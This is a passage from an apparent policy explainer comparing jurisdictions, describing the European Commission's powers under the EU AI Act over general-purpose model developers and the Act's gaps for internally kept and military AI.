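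The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the European market and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These measures limit the company's power as well as the risk of accidents, because it can't choose its inspector or refuse inspection. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it offers much less protection against an American company that keeps its best AI for itself. It also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.
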